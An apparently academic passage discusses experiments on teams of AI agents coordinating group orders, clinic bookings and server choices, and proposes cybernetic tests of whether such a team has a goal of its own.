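The group orders illustrate Wiener's point about replies. In each scenario, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or booking. But the request was in that agent's context at the decisive moment in only 47% to 67% of runs. The senders had not made sure that their message arrived. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages,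 Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of runs, compared with 46% of reruns without the check.

Messages did not always help. In the clinic, where all the agents could read shared patient notes, teams did at least as well without direct messages for four of the five models. Clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above their coordinator. Separate agents therefore don't have to do worse than a coordinator, but a remedy that worked in one setting often didn't work in another.

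These results are also relevant to what a group's goal could be. The agents had no common goal, and the researchers chose how to score the group. A low score shows that the arrangement served the users badly, not that a larger agent tried to do something and failed.

### A disturbance that no member corrects alone

Better evidence for a group goal would come from disturbing a quantity that belongs to the group and seeing whether the group restores it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, came close to such a test. Sixteen agents each had one job to run on either of two servers. Each agent was instructed to finish its own job, with no mention of the group.

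In one version, server A could take six jobs a round and server B two. When agents running on GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, all sixteen chose A, the ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the counts, the jobs finished sooner. Each agent's response was reasonable, but the group overcorrected, like a controller whose gain, K, is too large.

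In another version, server A failed and then recovered, but the official report still listed it as unavailable. When nine jobs remained, the researchers showed the agents a record of a successful request to A. The two servers together could have finished eight jobs. In all 24 Claude Haiku 5.5 groups whose agents also knew that a recovery would last, the agents found the new capacity, but the group did not adjust to it. All nine agents chose A, so six jobs finished and B went unused.

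The researchers then gave the agents numbers without saying what they were for. With two other models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups finished more jobs when every member had a different number than when all had the same one. The share of agents choosing each server barely changed. The improvement came from how the agents' choices combined, so it is a property of the group. It doesn't require the group to have a goal.

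A stricter test would apply Powers's method to a quantity that no member has been told to control, such as whether both servers stay busy. The experimenter would force several agents onto server A and see whether the others moved to server B. Cutting off the messages should then end this control, and no member should be able to restore the balance alone. Riedl's game can't provide this evidence, because every member is told to reach the target.

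A group that passed the test might still be only a collection of agents pursuing their own interests. Drivers who each avoid the slower of two roads will keep the traffic balanced even if none of them wants balance. To check for this, the experimenter could guarantee that each agent's job will finish no matter which server it chooses. If the agents then crowded onto server A, the earlier balance was a by-product of their own goals.

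The clearest case of machines forming a larger agent would be a team that keeps two servers busy after each disturbance, even though its members have only narrow instructions, such as reporting the length of a queue or moving a job when asked. No member would have the goal of keeping both servers busy, just as neither a thermometer nor a switch alone keeps a room warm. A critic could still say that the goal belongs to whoever designed the team, which is the same objection as saying that a torpedo's goal belongs to its designer.
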